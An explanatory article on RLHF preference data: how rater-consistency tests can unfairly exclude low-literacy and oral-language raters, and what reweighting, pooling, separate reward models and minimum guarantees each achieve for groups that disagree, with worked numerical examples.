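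Ghafouri and colleagues called raters inconsistent if their harm scores varied almost as much within a theme, such as child harm, as across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Dropping the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

Dropping the less consistent raters may have a smaller effect than the headline figure suggests. In the simulation in the paper's appendix, panels of five judged each prompt. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The two add up to 28 changes, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them. Drawing the panels from any random half of the raters would also change some verdicts.

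The measure is debatable because the themes contain both mild and severe prompts. A person who carefully distinguishes between them will have varied scores and may look inconsistent. The repeated and reworded items are better evidence that some answers are unstable.

Education, income, age and other traits did little to predict which raters were inconsistent, so developers could not have used them to screen those raters out in advance. But everyone in the dataset had read 150 English prompts, so the result may not hold for people who find the task hard.

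### Unsettled preferences or an unsuitable task

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding answers that fail consistency tests or giving them less weight. This could reduce the influence of signers, low-literacy users and speakers of seldom-written languages, even after a study has made the effort to recruit them. A listener who forgot the first answer may choose differently the second time, just as someone with no opinion might.

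Suppose a rater has a firm preference, but a confusing phone menu makes them record the wrong answer one time in four. When asked the same question twice, they give matching answers if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Someone who guesses gives matching answers 50% of the time. A study that drops everyone who changes more than one of four repeated choices would lose about 48% of the people using the confusing menu but only 5% of readers who slip one time in 20, although both groups have equally firm preferences.

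Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. This suits crowdworkers who rate hundreds of items, but a person who hears ten pairs in a session gives too few repeats for researchers to judge them fairly as an individual. Researchers can still compare groups and interfaces.

The following test changes the interface but keeps the answers the same. It combines repeated items with pairs that have an obvious winner. Nobody appears to have tried it with these groups.

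1. Choose two clear pairs, in which one answer is plainly useless, and two real pairs from the study.
2. Randomly assign 60 people from the group to the usual interface or an easier one. In the easier version, a person explains the task, offers replays and lets the rater place a stone instead of pressing a key.
3. A few days later, repeat all four pairs in reverse order, using the same interface for each person.
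4. Count how often people prefer the same answer both times, separately for clear and real pairs. Each interface provides 60 repeats of each kind, so a difference of less than about 17 percentage points may be chance.

| Clear pairs | Real pairs | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| More consistent with the easier interface | More consistent with the easier interface | The usual interface is causing errors | Keep the raters, change the interface and ask again |
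| Consistent with both | More consistent with the easier interface | The usual interface makes close comparisons too hard | Change the interface and ask again |
| Consistent with both | About 50% with both | People have no settled preference between these answers | Do not train on these choices |
| Consistent with both | Consistent with both, but people choose different answers | People really disagree | Keep both views |
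| Inconsistent with both | Any result | People may not understand the task in either form | Redesign the task with the community |

A repeat rate well below 50% suggests that people are choosing by position, because someone who always picks the last answer will switch every time the order is reversed. Raters who can read should take the same test, because their results show how consistent people can realistically be on these pairs.

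If a developer still excludes raters, they should apply the same rule to every group. They should also report how many people were excluded from each group and whether excluding them changed the preferred answer.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

Suppose 900 readers and 100 non-readers compare two answers, and 70% of the readers but only 20% of the non-readers prefer A. A then gets 630 + 20 = 650 votes, or 65% of the total. If each group makes up half the population the model will serve, A's weighted share is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%, and B wins. On the Bradley–Terry scale, weighting moves A from 0.62 ahead of B to 0.20 behind.

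To get this result, the developer divides each group's share of the population by its share of the sample. Each reader's vote counts as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each non-reader's as 0.5/0.1 = 5. The result then depends heavily on the 100 non-readers. The precision lost is commonly measured with the statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000²/(900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or 360 with unrounded weights.

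Setting recruitment targets of 180 readers and 180 non-readers would give the same effective sample with 640 fewer people, which is much cheaper than correcting an unbalanced sample afterwards. With only five non-readers among the 1,000, each would need a weight of 100 and the effective sample would be about 20. With no non-readers, there would be nobody to weight. Giving more weight to readers with little schooling would only assume that they choose as non-readers would.

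Weighting also assumes that the non-readers who took part resemble those who did not. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) explains that weights correct the size of each category but not differences within it. It cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error. If all 100 non-readers came from one city clinic, weighting would give that clinic more influence, and non-readers from villages would still be missing.

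The population shares are partly the developer's choice. They could match the people who use a chatbot today, the people the developer hopes to serve, or a whole country. In this example, B wins whenever non-readers make up more than 40% of the chosen population. The developer should publish the shares it used along with each group's own result, because no one can tell from 65% or 45% alone how strongly the groups disagree.

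Weighting has had a small effect in tests on trained models. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) weighted 1,394 PRISM raters to resemble US adults on seven traits, including education. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers using principles written by a broadly representative US panel. The model trained on weighted data beat the one trained on unweighted data in 52% of comparisons. A model trained only on data from a representative panel of 145 raters beat the unweighted model in 62%.

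Sana and colleagues set each person's weight to their chance of being drawn for the panel, so the two methods have the same training objective when averaged over many panels. The panel's advantage may come from the particular people drawn or from repeated training on fewer examples, so it doesn't show that developers should discard most of their data. Neither method could add the views of people missing from PRISM.

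A developer who can weight only one step should usually weight the evaluation. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) recommends this for models built on health surveys, where weighting changed a model's measured performance even when the model stayed the same. For preference data, a weighted evaluation would measure how well the model serves the intended population, however it was trained.

### Four ways to combine groups that disagree

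A developer can pool all the votes, weight the groups, train a separate reward model for each, or guarantee each group a minimum. The table applies these methods to the 900 readers and 100 non-readers.

| Method | What people get | Readers who get the answer they prefer | Non-readers who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | A | 70% | 20% |
| Weighting the groups equally | B | 30% | 80% |
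| Separate reward models | A for readers, B for non-readers | 70% | 80% |
| Highest possible minimum, without knowing who is who | A or B at random, half the time each | 50% | 50% |

Pooling is simple, uses all the data and doesn't require anyone to reveal their group. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can also favour compromises. With enough data and a flexible reward model, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda rule.

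Suppose 55 readers like a long answer best, a medium one next and a very short one least, while 45 non-readers prefer medium, then short, then long. The long answer beats each alternative 55% of the time. The medium one beats the long one 45% of the time and the short one 100% of the time, which averages 72.5%, so pooling favours it. But if the developer first replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, the long answer wins both its comparisons and ranks first. Developers who pool should therefore keep the individual votes.

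Separate reward models can serve groups with different tastes better than one pooled model. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. The pooled model predicted 46.9% of their choices, while separate models predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. This shows that the method can work when groups have clear and opposing tastes, but the researchers built those tastes into the simulation. With real people, a small group may not provide enough data for its own model.

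The simplest way to guarantee every group a minimum is to train mainly for whichever group is currently worst off. *APPA* (2026) objects that this ignores what the other groups could contribute at each step, and instead adjusts all the groups' weights during training. A group may look badly served only because its labels are noisy, so developers should check the interface before giving its answers more weight.

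A newer method compares the satisfaction each group gets with the most it could get from a single policy of its own. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a guarantee that covers many groups at once, even when they overlap, as low-literacy users and oral-language speakers do. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, dividing the satisfaction a group could have had from one fixed policy by the satisfaction it got. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. That group therefore got about 93% of the possible satisfaction instead of 78%.

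This guarantee requires more comparisons when the smallest group is a smaller share of the population, so a group of 1% needs ten times as many as a group of 10%. If signers are about 0.9% of people, a random sample needs roughly 110,000 comparisons to include 1,000 from signers. Recruiting signers directly would require far fewer comparisons, but the proof assumes a random sample of users.

Brodkey's method and separate reward models both require knowing which group a user belongs to when the model answers. Few people will want a chatbot to record that they cannot read. A phone service can choose the length and wording of its answers without such a record by using a reward model trained on listeners' choices, because all its callers are listening. Callers who want more detail can ask for it.

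Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a chatbot may recommend a dose for a sick child. Choosing at random would be absurd in these cases, and separate models would protect some families less than others. The groups and the developer should agree in advance on a minimum that every group must accept, and reject any answer below it even if it wins the overall vote.
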